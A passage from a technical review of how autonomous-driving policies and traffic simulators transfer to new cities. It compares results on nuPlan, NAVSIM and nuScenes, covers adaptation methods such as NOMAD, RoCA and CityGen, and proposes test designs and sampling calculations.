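| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

In the Singapore column, the policy trained in Singapore has the lowest score, so the American policies' low scores there are not strong evidence that they can't cope with left-hand traffic. In Pittsburgh, the policies trained in Las Vegas and Boston also beat the local one. With so little local data, a policy from elsewhere can be better than a local policy despite the differences in roads and drivers.

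The amount of data seems to matter more than the city. Across all test scenes, the single-city policies scored 68.6, 65.0, 57.4 and 48.5, in order from most training hours to fewest. Naeinian and colleagues attribute the Singapore policy's poor transfer to both the small amount of Singapore data and the side of the road people drive on, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Training each policy on 5.8 hours would help separate the two. The Singapore test set is also small, with 13 scenes and 1.1 hours of driving.

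Training on all four cities raised the Singapore score to 59.9, almost 15 points above the best single-city policy. Some of the gain may come from the Singapore recordings and some from the greater variety of American ones. A policy trained on the three American cities together would show how much each contributes, but the study doesn't include one.

Naeinian and colleagues rank the training cities by each policy's average score in the three other cities, which puts Boston first. This ranking is unfair to Las Vegas, because the average for its policy excludes Las Vegas itself, the easiest test city. In Pittsburgh and Singapore, where neither policy had trained, the Las Vegas policy did better than the Boston one.

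Performance again depends heavily on the backbone. With self-supervised backbones, the Singapore-trained TransFuser averaged from 25.7 to 49.9 in the other three cities. All 12 backbones pretrained on nuScenes did worse than ResNet34, which averaged 48.9. The same kind of pretraining helped more when the policy used only cameras, so it isn't a reliable fix.

This test is only partly closed-loop, although Naeinian and colleagues call it closed-loop. The policy plans four seconds of driving once, and a simulator moves the vehicle along that plan through replayed traffic. The policy never replans from a position caused by its own mistakes, so small errors have little chance to compound.

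Navhard, a harder NAVSIM test, adds a second stage in which the policy plans again from synthetic follow-up views. *4D-WAM* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that TransFuser's lane-keeping score fell from 94.2 in the first stage to 45.4 in the second, and its collision-avoidance score from 96.2 to 77.7. Its overall score was 23.1, compared with 76.7 on the standard test under the same scoring rules, although navhard's scenes are also harder. A transferred policy could score well on the standard test and still drive badly after its first mistake.

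Fu and colleagues also ran a NAVSIM-trained policy on Waymo recordings without retraining it. The policy's planned paths look close to the recorded ones in a few example scenes, including scenes at night. They report no error or collision figures for this transfer, so readers can't tell how often it works.

### From Las Vegas to the rest of nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark has a city test that includes full closed-loop driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver, the imitation-trained policy from their main comparison, on Las Vegas data alone. Its scores run from 0 to 1:

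| Tested in | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

UrbanDriver receives maps and tracked road users instead of images, so a city's appearance can't affect it. Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the low Singapore scores to left-hand traffic. That probably explains some of the loss, but scores fell nearly as much in open loop in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right. The open-loop score fell by 0.63 in Singapore and by 0.50 in Pittsburgh. In the two closed-loop tests, the Pittsburgh loss was between half and two thirds of the Singapore loss.

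The test with reacting traffic gives a rare hint about the effect of driving style, because its cars react by the same formula in every city. If local drivers' reactions caused much of the loss, the loss should be smaller in this test than with replayed local traffic. It was larger in Singapore and Pittsburgh and about the same in Boston. Most of this policy's closed-loop loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar roads and starting situations.

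Karnchanachari and colleagues didn't train a separate policy in each target city, so the transfer gaps are unknown. Because UrbanDriver also received a detailed, human-annotated map of each new city, the transfer is zero-shot only in that the policy had no local driving data.

Other policies trained on the same Las Vegas streets transfer with almost no loss. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on real maps but no recorded driving. Copies of the policy drive among each other and rule-based road users, and learn from rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Starting positions, vehicle sizes, vehicle dynamics and rewards vary at random.

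Wu, Rangesh and colleagues trained separate policies on different sets of maps and scored each with a version of the Sim Agents realism score. In Singapore, a policy trained only on American nuPlan maps scored 0.747, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The policy trained on Las Vegas did about as well in the other cities as the policy trained on all of them. A second test replayed traffic around the automated vehicle and measured only that vehicle's safety. The choice of training maps again made little difference.

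A policy can evidently handle left-hand traffic without having trained on it. These policies apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes on the map. Other policies learn to keep to one side of the road. In one example from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a policy trained in Singapore keeps left in Boston and causes a head-on collision. The contrast with UrbanDriver suggests that its losses come from what it learned by imitation, not from any inherent difficulty of Singapore's roads. It may have learned driving patterns specific to Las Vegas, or it may have had too little of the practice in unusual positions that random starting points provide.

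The TerraZero method can also generate traffic, since one policy can control every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a scene. On Waymo scenes, a policy trained on nuPlan maps scored 0.733 for vehicle realism, and one trained on Waymo maps scored 0.740. That gap of 0.007 is much smaller than the 0.038 that SMART lost in the same direction, but TerraZero's policies never learned from human drivers, so they had no local driving habits to transfer. They also reproduce recorded driving less closely, with a minADE of 6.07 meters for the policy trained on Waymo maps and 7.92 for the one trained on nuPlan maps, against 1.84 for a SMART model trained on Waymo recordings. Without human data, a policy has no examples of how people in a particular city yield and merge, which is a limitation when a generator must show that behavior.

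## Adapting a model to a new city with little or no local data

The TerraZero policies, trained on maps alone, performed almost as well in a new city, but they had not learned human driving habits. A developer who wants human-like traffic has to train a model on driving recorded elsewhere and then adapt it. Some adaptation methods need nothing from the target city, while others need the local driver handbook, a map, unlabeled images, or a few recorded drives. The data a method uses limits what it can correct. A handbook contains the rules, a map contains the road layout, and images mainly show what the city looks like, but only recorded movement shows driving habits, including how well drivers obey the rules.

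Most of these methods adapt the driving policy or perception system of a single vehicle. Two, NOMAD and Causal Driving Pattern Transfer, produce models that can also control the surrounding traffic, so they could serve as scenario generators.

### No data from the target

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, try to make camera-based policies more robust before they leave the source city. RoCA adds a library of 7,168 learned reference vectors to the policy, each paired with a recorded path. It then uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples. The process compares a vector e, which describes the current scene, with the references B in the best-matching group:

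path = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ W

variance = κ(e) − κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ κ(e, B)ᵀ + noise

Here w̄ is the group's average path, W contains the individual paths' deviations from that average, and κ measures similarity. The variance is large when the scene resembles none of the references. Training fits the policy to both these predictions and the recorded paths.

This extra training reduced the average error of SparseDrive, which Fang and colleagues also tested, from 0.90 to 0.79 meters when the policy moved from Boston to Singapore, and from 1.01 to 0.89 meters in the other direction. For another policy, VAD, the error fell from 1.25 to 1.18 meters and from 1.16 to 1.01 meters in the same two transfers. RoCA seems to improve VAD in general, not just its transfer, because it also lowered VAD's error by 0.15 meters on the standard nuScenes test, which has both cities in the training data. That is about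 as much as in the better of VAD's two transfers. SparseDrive's error fell by only 0.02 meters on the standard test, so its larger gains in the transfers look more specific to the change of city.

### A driver handbook

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that adapts driving plans to local rules. LLaDA takes a plan in words, such as turning right at a red light, and a description of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. GPT-4, a large language model, picks one or two keywords from this input, and software finds the paragraphs of the local driving handbook that contain them. GPT-4 then rewrites the plan to follow the rules in those paragraphs. In New York, the new plan is not to turn right on red unless a sign allows it.

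Li and colleagues tested LLaDA with GPT-Driver, a planner built on a language model. They trained GPT-Driver on the Singapore part of nuScenes and ran it in Boston. LLaDA's instructions reduced the average error from 0.63 to 0.62 meters and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. These gains may be small because local rules matter little over a three-second plan. Li and colleagues give no result for a GPT-Driver trained in Boston, so it is unclear how much of the transfer gap LLaDA closes.

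Li and colleagues consider LLaDA too slow to run inside a vehicle's control loop. Its speed would matter less in a scenario generator, which doesn't have to run in real time. CTG++ already turns written requests into guidance for simulated traffic, so a developer could probably do the same with handbook rules. The larger problem is that drivers don't always follow the handbook. At Chinese zebra crossings, simulated traffic that followed it would yield far more often than real drivers do.

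### A map: NOMAD

A developer with a map of the new city can already run a rule-based simulator. In Liang's comparison on Waymo scenes, SUMO reached 86.9% of the best learned simulator's realism score with about 0.001% of that simulator's model size. But SUMO's rules reflect local driving only to the extent that the developer sets their parameters to match it.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* introduces NOMAD, which starts with a policy learned from human driving in the source city and adapts it using the target map and rough figures for speed and traffic density. The main experiment transfers a policy from Boston to Singapore within nuPlan.

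The first step is behavior cloning on 3,200 Boston scenarios of nine seconds each, eight hours in total. Every tenth of a second, the resulting policy π⁰ sets how far a car moves forward and sideways and how much it turns. Its inputs are the car's speed and goal, the nearby lanes and the other vehicles.

Software then generates eight scenes for each of 3,200 pieces of the Singapore map. It draws the number of vehicles from a distribution of local traffic density, places them along the lanes, gives them speeds averaging 85% of the speed limit, and picks a goal for each one further along its route. The scenes contain only these starting positions, speeds and goals, not any driving. The experiment still took summary figures from Singapore recordings, namely the density distribution and the highest starting speed in each recorded scene, which replaced the speed limits missing from the map. Traffic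 density and speed limits could both come from sources other than recorded drives.

In the last step, copies of the policy drive all the vehicles in these scenes and learn from rewards, a method called *self-play*. A car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Training maximizes this objective:

J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − λ · E[ (1/H) Σₜ D_KL( π⁰(·|oₜ) ‖ π_θ(·|oₜ) ) ]

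J_PPO(θ) = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ],  with ρ = π_θ(a|o) / π_old(a|o)

J_PPO comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The advantage A measures how much better action a turned out than expected, given the car's observation o. The ratio ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability before the update. Clipping at ε = 0.2 removes the incentive to change that probability by more than 20% in one update.

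The second part of J(θ) is a penalty with weight λ = 0.08 that keeps the adapted policy π_θ near the Boston policy π⁰. It averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π⁰ ‖ π_θ) over the H steps of a drive. This divergence is large when π_θ almost never does something that π⁰ often did. In the earlier example, where drivers in the source city yield 80% of the time, the divergence would be 0.33 if adaptation lowered that rate to 40%, and 3.2 if it lowered it to 1%.

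The reward favors whatever yielding gets cars to their goals without a crash, and the penalty favors the rate at which Boston drivers yield. Nothing in the objective depends on how often Singapore drivers yield, so the adapted policy would match their rate only by coincidence.

### Success in Singapore

These are the results on 800 recorded Singapore scenes that NOMAD had not used. Success means reaching the goal within nine seconds, and realism is the 2023 version of the Sim Agents score:

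| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Cloned in Boston | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Cloned in Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human driving, in the policy's action format | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions saved at different points in training. Later versions tend to succeed more often but drive a little less realistically. Human driving reaches only 88.3% because rounding it to the policy's discrete actions makes some cars miss their goals.

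NOMAD raises success by 45 to 52 percentage points, but the policy cloned from Boston drivers trails the one cloned from Singapore drivers by only about 13. The Singapore policy still fails in 44.5% of episodes, so roughly three quarters of the Boston policy's failures would remain even with the same amount of local training data. Much of NOMAD's gain therefore comes from correcting weak imitation rather than a mismatch between cities. The NOMAD paper also attributes the Singapore policy's modest result to the small amount of data.

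Practice on the local map still seems to matter. A policy trained with the same cloning and self-play entirely in Boston did better in Singapore than the cloned policy, but far worse than NOMAD. This is hard to reconcile with TerraZero, whose policies scored almost the same in Singapore whether or not they had trained on the Singapore map. TerraZero's randomized vehicles and rewards may have given its policies more varied practice. The Singapore scenes in nuPlan also all come from one district, so NOMAD practiced on the same road network it was tested on.

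A policy trained with both Singapore recordings and self-play did only modestly better than NOMAD. This comparison is a more relevant measure of what local recordings add, because both policies drive competently. However, the scores may understate how much information about driving style the recordings contain, since neither success nor realism measures yielding directly.

### Causes of failure

The team also sorted the failed episodes by what went wrong. The figures are percentages of all episodes, and an episode in which a car both left the road and collided counts in both rows:

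| | Boston to Singapore, before | After NOMAD | Singapore to Boston, before | After NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |
| Failed and left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Failed and collided | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

When the Boston policy failed in Singapore before adaptation, it left the road nine times as often as it collided. This suggests that road layout was a larger problem than driving style, since a driver who misjudges when to yield might crash or hold up traffic but would rarely drive off the road. In one example, two cars drift off a Singapore street because its lanes are narrower than those in Boston. But the table has no column for the policy cloned in Singapore, which may also leave the road often, so weak imitation could account for many of the departures.

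Driving side seems to be a small part of the layout problem. When the team mirrored the Singapore scenes so that traffic kept right, the Boston policy's success rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%, closing about an eighth of the transfer gap. Mirroring Boston for the Singapore policy raised success from 36.7% to 38.2%, closing about a twelfth of the gap there. Realism fell slightly in Singapore and by 0.03 in Boston, so mirroring may have introduced new problems. NOMAD also brought similar gains in transfer from Boston to Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right.

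The low collision figures are weak evidence about driving style, because the test has no Singapore drivers in it. The same policy controls every moving vehicle, and local habits remain only in the starting positions, speeds and goals. Traffic is also sparse. The typical test scene starts with three vehicles, about 27 meters from their nearest neighbors, compared with 124 meters in the generated training scenes. Collisions may be more common in Boston partly because its traffic is nearly twice as dense. Some collisions may also be missing from the table, because a car that hits another and still reaches its goal counts as a success.

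A second test replaced the surrounding vehicles with recorded ones. NOMAD succeeded less often than with copies of itself, which the team attributes to recorded drivers not following the conventions the copies had learned. It still beat the cloned policies by a wide margin. In a third test, policies from five separate training runs drove among each other with no loss of performance. They may all have shared a Boston convention, though, because the penalty tied each of them to the same Boston policy.

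### The contribution of the Boston prior

Without the cloned policy and the penalty, self-play on the Singapore map reached the goal about 99% of the time, but its realism leveled off between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. Most of the difference is in speeds, accelerations and use of the road. The cloned policy learned how people handle a car from the Boston data, and this apparently carries over well enough to raise realism in Singapore.

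NOMAD loses some of this knowledge during adaptation. From the start of training to the end, the map component of the realism score rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87, as its cars became much better at following Singapore's roads. The motion component fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, as the cars became slightly worse at accelerating like people. The interaction component barely changed, so by this measure the cars interacted about as much like Singapore drivers as before.

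*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* acknowledges that map structure alone does not capture local driving culture and social conventions. The realism score doesn't directly assess signaling, horn use or courtesy gestures. A developer could use NOMAD to generate traffic, since its policy can drive every car in a scene, but the traffic would combine Singapore's roads with driving habits that come from Boston and from the reward. The map also doesn't show where people park along the curb, and NOMAD can become too cautious to pass a row of parked cars in time.

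Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used the same reward on Waymo maps with no human prior. Their simulated drivers reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 new scenes, and 0.44% of vehicles collided. The drivers did much worse in rare situations. When the researchers placed the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, success fell to 53.5%. It rose to 100% after 15 minutes of further training on those scenes.

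This suggests a developer could quickly teach simulated drivers an unusual local maneuver. But Cornelisse and colleagues measured the recovery on the same 13 scenes they had trained on, so it isn't clear whether the skill extends to other scenes. They also leave open how closely these drivers resemble real ones.

### Unlabeled images

Qian and colleagues designed CityGen to use unlabeled video from the target city. A vision-language model captions frames from Boston. A diffusion model then repaints labeled Singapore scenes in Boston's style, keeping every lane and vehicle in place so that the original labels still apply. Perception systems and planners train first on the repainted images and then on real ones from Singapore.

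In Boston, detection precision rose from 10.2 to 13.1, closing 46% of the gap to a model trained on both cities. The overlap score for ground labeling rose from 43.5 to 50.8, closing 23% of the gap. The planner's error fell from 1.05 to 0.98 meters, and its collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.35%. A simpler image-enhancement method lowered the collision rate almost as much, to 0.353%, so that improvement may not depend on Boston's appearance. Appearance matters more for detection, where precision reached only 11.2 when the captions came from Singapore instead of Boston.

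The repainted scenes have Boston's buildings and light but still show Singapore's streets, with traffic on the left, so CityGen can't correct layout or behavior shift. It doesn't help a generator that works from maps and tracks, although a developer could use it to turn generated traffic into camera images when the system under test needs them.

RoCA can also adapt with unlabeled images. The Gaussian process predicts a path for each new image, and the policy trains on that prediction as if it were the recorded path. In Boston, this reduced SparseDrive's error to 0.69 meters, close to the 0.67 meters achieved by ordinary fine-tuning on all the labeled Boston data. The gap was larger in Singapore, where the error was 0.71 meters with RoCA and 0.54 with fine-tuning. If the library contains only paths from the source city, this method can teach the policy to recognize familiar situations in new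 scenery, but not driving habits specific to the new city.

### A few recorded drives

Fine-tuning on a small amount of labeled data can help little. Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned the Boston-trained SparseDrive on a random 5% of the Singapore training samples, or roughly five minutes of data. The error fell only from 0.90 to 0.89 meters, and the collision rate rose from 0.17% to 0.20%. With RoCA's added training target, the same amount of random data gave an error of 0.71 meters, and choosing the samples with the highest variance instead gave 0.67 meters.

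Most of the gain came from the added training target rather than from choosing uncertain samples, which is the best-known part of this approach. Selection also reduces labeling more than driving, because someone has to record the whole city before the software can identify unfamiliar images. The same idea could help a developer choose which junctions to record for a scenario generator, though Yasarla and colleagues designed RoCA for end-to-end planners.

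LLaDA, CityGen and RoCA all report average errors for planners that moved from Singapore to Boston within nuScenes, which allows a rough comparison:

| Method | Data from Boston | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCA | none | 1.01 m | 0.89 m | 13% |
| LLaDA | driver handbook | 0.63 m | 0.62 m | 2% |
| CityGen | unlabeled video | 1.05 m | 0.98 m | 6% |
| RoCA | unlabeled images | 1.01 m | 0.69 m | 32% |
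| RoCA | 5% of labeled samples | 1.01 m | 0.62 m | 39% |
| RoCA | 15% of labeled samples | 1.01 m | 0.51 m | 49% |
| RoCA | all labeled samples | 1.01 m | 0.51 m | 50% |

The planners and scoring details differ, so only the RoCA rows are directly comparable. In those rows, labeling more than 15% of the Boston data brought almost no further benefit. All the tests were open-loop.

Few-shot methods for traffic simulators are rarer. SMART's fine-tuning took one epoch but used the whole Waymo training set. Training on pooled datasets also requires a lot of local data. AdaptiveDriver needs only two seconds of local movement, but uses it to set five car-following parameters.

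In *Transferring Causal Driving Patterns for Generalizable Traffic Simulation with Diffusion-Based Distillation*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapt a complete traffic model from Waymo data to the INTERACTION dataset. They train a student model to match the internal features and action probabilities of a teacher, Huang and colleagues' diffusion model. The teacher then generates new scenes from a few INTERACTION samples, guided away from collisions and toward paths similar to the recorded ones, and the student continues training on these scenes. Chen and colleagues don't say how many samples they used.

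They ran both models in closed loop, with the automated vehicle following its recorded path and the model controlling the other vehicles:

| Measure | Waymo, teacher | Waymo, adapted student | INTERACTION, teacher | INTERACTION, adapted student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10.4% | 7.6% | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| Off-road | 5.9% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Wrong way | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Distance from recorded paths | 2.31 m | 1.89 m | 2.59 m | 2.11 m |

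The student is better on both datasets, so some of its advantage on INTERACTION comes from general improvement. Distance from the recorded paths fell by 18% on each. Road departures fell by 56% on INTERACTION but only 8% on Waymo, which suggests that the adaptation mainly helped with unfamiliar roads, as it did in NOMAD. The comparison includes no model trained fully on INTERACTION, so the remaining transfer gap is unknown.

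Of these methods, this one has the best chance of picking up local habits, because it generates traffic and learns from local drivers' movements. However, its name overstates what the training does. The student learns to agree with the teacher, and no step changes one driver's behavior to find out what it causes. Chen and colleagues measure similarity to local paths with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one path in time to fit another. This measure is poorly suited to yielding, because a car that stops for a pedestrian and a car that drives straight through pass the same points at different times, so they would look nearly identical when compared by position.

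A few recorded drives may still contain enough information to measure one local habit. As in the earlier example, 100 encounters are enough to estimate a yielding rate to within several percentage points. Getting that rate into the model is harder. If a developer measured the habit and built it into the simulation, self-play on a local map might adapt to it, much as Wang and colleagues' pedestrian adapted to its new traffic.

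## Designing a test of robustness to new places

A developer who moves a generator to a new city, with or without adapting it, needs to check whether its traffic resembles local traffic. The experiments described so far answer this only partly, because they changed several things at once or lacked an important comparison. The developer can combine the best parts of these experiments into one protocol and add a few tests that separate the effects of driving habits from those of roads and recording methods.

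### Choosing the split

The split between training and test data determines which causes of a drop in performance the test can identify. A developer can leave one city out of the training data, test on a different dataset, or do both. Doing both is closest to what many developers do in practice, but the test then can't show whether the new city or the new dataset caused the drop.

The overlap between nuPlan and nuScenes, which both cover Boston and Singapore, weakened the transfer test by Jing and colleagues, but a planned comparison can make use of it. Suppose a generator learns from some of nuPlan's Boston streets:

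| Test scenes | City | Dataset | Possible causes of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston in nuPlan, other streets | same | same | unfamiliar streets |
| Pittsburgh in nuPlan | new | same | roads and drivers |
| Singapore in nuPlan | new | same | roads, drivers and driving side |
| Boston in nuScenes | same | new | sensors, labels, map format and scene selection |
| Singapore in nuScenes | new | new | all of these |

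The loss on Boston's other streets is a baseline to subtract from the other losses. If the remaining loss in the bottom row is close to the sum of those in the two rows above it, the city and the dataset probably affect the loss independently. The complete comparison is a proposal, although researchers have tested predictors and policies on several of the city pairs. The nuScenes recordings of Boston come from the Seaport area, so a fair comparison would use only streets that both datasets cover.

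Listing the cities in the training and test sets is not enough to rule out overlap between them. Montali and colleagues explain that the roughly 576,000 Waymo clips are partly overlapping windows from 103,354 longer segments. With more than five clips per segment, a random split would put nearly identical traffic in both sets. Developers should split by segment and by street, and check whether any pretrained component has already learned from the target data.

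Each source city should also supply the same number of training scenes, because otherwise a city with more data can look like a better source. Converting all recordings to one format removes some differences but can introduce others. A further proposal is to measure the effect of the remaining differences by degrading the source recordings until they resemble the target's, for example by keeping only two positions per second, and retesting the generator in its source city. Any drop in performance comes from the recording method, since the city hasn't changed.

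### Reference models and scores

A generator's score on the target city or dataset is hard to interpret without three reference scores. The transfer gap is the difference between the generator's score and that of a model of the same design trained on the target. A constant-speed model's score shows how hard the scenes are, and the score of recorded traffic shows the highest score a generator can reasonably reach.

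The NOMAD experiment shows why all three are useful. In Singapore, the cloned Boston policy scored only 0.02 lower on realism than the cloned Singapore policy. That gap is small partly because neither policy is very good. On a scale where constant speed is 0% and recorded driving in the policy's action format is 100%, the Boston policy reached only 34% and the Singapore policy 45%.

The human score that serves as a ceiling also depends on the city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports that recorded drivers scored 0.858 in Singapore, 0.831 in Boston and 0.834 in Pittsburgh when their motion was not rounded to the policy's actions. A generator that scores the same in Singapore and Boston is therefore further from human driving in Singapore. A second sample of scenes from each city changed the human score by up to 0.005, so smaller differences between scene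 sets mean little.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, use a naive reference to judge trajectory predictors. They split about 45,000 Waymo scenes in several ways, which keeps the format and labeling constant. For one split, they turned each road map into a graph, grouped similar graphs, and reserved the most distinct groups for testing. These were mostly long, straight roads. The naive predictor receives only the vehicle's own past motion, without the map or other traffic. The errors are brier-minFDE, the measure Feng and colleagues used:

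| Predictor | Familiar roads | Reserved roads | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8.41 | 8.05 | 0.96 |
| AutoBot | 3.22 | 4.15 | 1.29 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.34 | 5.06 | 1.17 |
| Wayformer | 3.20 | 3.45 | 1.08 |
| MTR | 3.77 | 4.05 | 1.07 |

The naive predictor has the best ratio but by far the worst errors. It did slightly better on the reserved roads, which suggests that they weren't harder, so the other predictors probably did worse there because the roads were unfamiliar. AutoBot and Wayformer are almost equal on familiar roads but 0.7 apart on the reserved ones. Yet AutoBot's predicted paths came too close to another road user in only 1.7% of the reserved scenes, compared with 4.6% to 6.6% for the others. Which model looks best therefore depends on the measure a developer uses.

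Even this split doesn't completely isolate road shape. One of the reserved roads that Navarro and colleagues show is a high-speed corridor, so speeds may have changed along with road shape.

They also combine the results into two scores, quality (compared with the naive predictor) and stability (compared with the same model under a random split). Both scores take a geometric mean over familiar and unfamiliar scenes, which can hide a loss of accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. When they reserved the most safety-relevant scenes for testing, Wayformer's error was 10% higher on those scenes than on familiar ones, but its stability score was 1.03, slightly better than no change, because removing the difficult scenes had made the familiar part easier. For a transfer test, reporting the target error, the transfer gap and the error ratio together for each city is safer, because an average over cities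 could hide a failure in one of them.

### Testing behavior apart from layout

None of these scores directly measures local habits. For that, a developer can compare generated and recorded traffic on three quantities:

- Yielding rate: the share of encounters in which a driver lets the other road user go first.
- Accepted gaps: the gaps in traffic that entering drivers take, together with the ones they refuse.
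- Headway: the time between a car and its leader, measured separately at different speeds.

The test should compare encounters in the source city and the new city that have the same junction type, right-of-way rule and traffic density. The generator can start from the moment before each recorded encounter and produce many futures. If it makes drivers yield in 80% of the futures for a group of similar encounters, about 80% of the recorded drivers in that group should have yielded. Running the same check in the source city shows how much of the error existed before the generator was applied to the new city.

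Matching encounters is important because errors can cancel out. A generator whose drivers yield too often at crossings and too rarely at merges could still yield at the correct average rate. In their experiments, Montali and colleagues found that comparing distributions of quantities such as speed or jerk over a whole dataset had limited sensitivity.

The transfer experiments discussed earlier don't report how yielding rates or accepted gaps in generated traffic compare with those of local drivers. Hu and colleagues came closest by comparing approach speeds and times to collision at two American intersections. The NOMAD paper shows a transferred policy entering a Boston intersection without yielding and causing a crash, but this is a single example.

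Mirroring the map isolates the effect of which side of the road traffic drives on. NOMAD mirrored the target city and found only a small benefit. A cleaner test, which the paper doesn't include, would mirror the source city instead. The Boston policy succeeded in 55.8% of ordinary Boston scenes. Comparing that with its success rate in mirrored Boston scenes would measure the effect of changing sides while the streets, drivers and recording method stay the same.

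To isolate the effect of one driving habit, a developer could create two sets of artificial recordings on the same maps, with simulated drivers who yield 80% of the time in one set and 40% in the other. A generator trained on one set and tested on the other would face only behavior shift. The experiment would also show which standard scores are sensitive to the change. Wang and colleagues did something similar with their simulated pedestrian, but speed and traffic density changed along with yielding.

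*ReactSim-Bench* holds the map and the starting scene fixed and changes the tested vehicle's path. In its 2,636 nuPlan scenes, the vehicle takes a different path from the recorded one, such as another turn, a lane change or an earlier stop. If the other cars repeat their recorded movements, at least one hits the vehicle in 83% of scenes. The benchmark counts collisions in which the simulated driver is at fault. SMART averaged 0.013 of these per scene when it controlled every vehicle, but 0.142 when the tested vehicle followed its new path.

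That elevenfold increase occurred even though the dataset stayed the same, and SMART's average displacement error was only 0.80 meters when it controlled every agent. A generator can evidently reproduce recordings well and still respond badly to a vehicle that does something new. Repeating this test in an unfamiliar city, with a locally trained generator for comparison, would show whether the responses get worse there.

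| Test | What stays the same | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the target map | target streets | done for a driving policy |
| Mirror the source scenes | streets, drivers, recording | proposal |
| Change the tested vehicle's path | map and starting scene | done within nuPlan |
| Compare yielding, gaps and headways with local recordings | junction type, rules, density | proposal; related measures at two intersections |
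| Change only how often drivers yield | everything else | proposal; done together with speed and density |

### Sampling error

A test with few scenes can't distinguish between cities. If a share p of n independent scenes ends in a collision, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

A collision rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points with 100 scenes and ±19 with 25. With 25 scenes per city, the difference between two cities has an interval of about ±27 points, so measured rates of 30% and 50% would be compatible with no difference. Narrowing the interval for a single city's rate to ±3 points requires about 1,000 scenes.

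These figures hold only if the scenes are independent. Scenes from the same junction or the same few minutes of driving tend to have similar outcomes. If 100 scenes come from 20 junctions, five from each, and the correlation between scenes at the same junction is 0.3, they contain only as much information as 45 independent scenes (100 / 2.2). The interval widens from ±10 to ±14 points. It is therefore better to add junctions than to add scenes per junction.

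Measuring a driving habit such as yielding takes fewer recordings than measuring how often rare crashes happen. If the generated yielding rate is 40% and the real rate differs by 10 percentage points, roughly 190 independent recorded encounters give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The generated rate adds little uncertainty because the developer can generate as many simulated futures as needed.

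### Keeping the most dangerous of 16 versions

Keeping only the most dangerous of 16 versions of each scene, as Jing and colleagues did, raises the reported collision rate. If each version has an independent probability q of a collision, the reported rate is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶:

| Collisions per version | Scenes with at least one collision in 16 versions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |
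| 60% | almost 100% |

A threefold difference in danger, from 20% to 60%, almost disappears after selection. Readers also can't calculate the share of all versions with a collision from the reported rate, because versions of the same scene aren't independent. If 40% of scenes have at least one collision, that share could be anywhere from 2.5%, if only one version of each of those scenes has a collision, to 40%, if every version does.

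A paper should report the average crash rate over all versions beside the rate for the selected versions. Neither rate estimates the crash rate on real roads if the generator steers drivers toward collisions. The confidence interval depends on the number of scenes, so 16 versions of each of 100 scenes don't count as 1,600 independent tests.

### Altered road shapes

Developers can test unfamiliar layouts without any data from a new city. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, did this by bending the roads in recorded scenes. With x measured along the vehicle's direction of travel, they move each map point sideways:

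(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − b))

The function f is zero for negative values, so the road stays unchanged up to b, 5 meters ahead. For a single turn, f equals α₂x^α₃ over the first α₁ meters and then continues in a straight line. With the example values (α₁ = 10, α₂ = 0.002, α₃ = 3), the road shifts 2 meters sideways over 10 meters and then runs at about 31 degrees to its old direction. Other functions create two opposite turns or a series of ripples.

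A bend could be too sharp for the vehicle's speed, so Bahari and colleagues slow the vehicle's past motion to at most:

v_max = √(μgR)

μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is the acceleration due to gravity, and R is the radius of the tightest bend. At a radius of 13 meters, about that of the example turn, the limit is 9.4 m/s (34 km/h).

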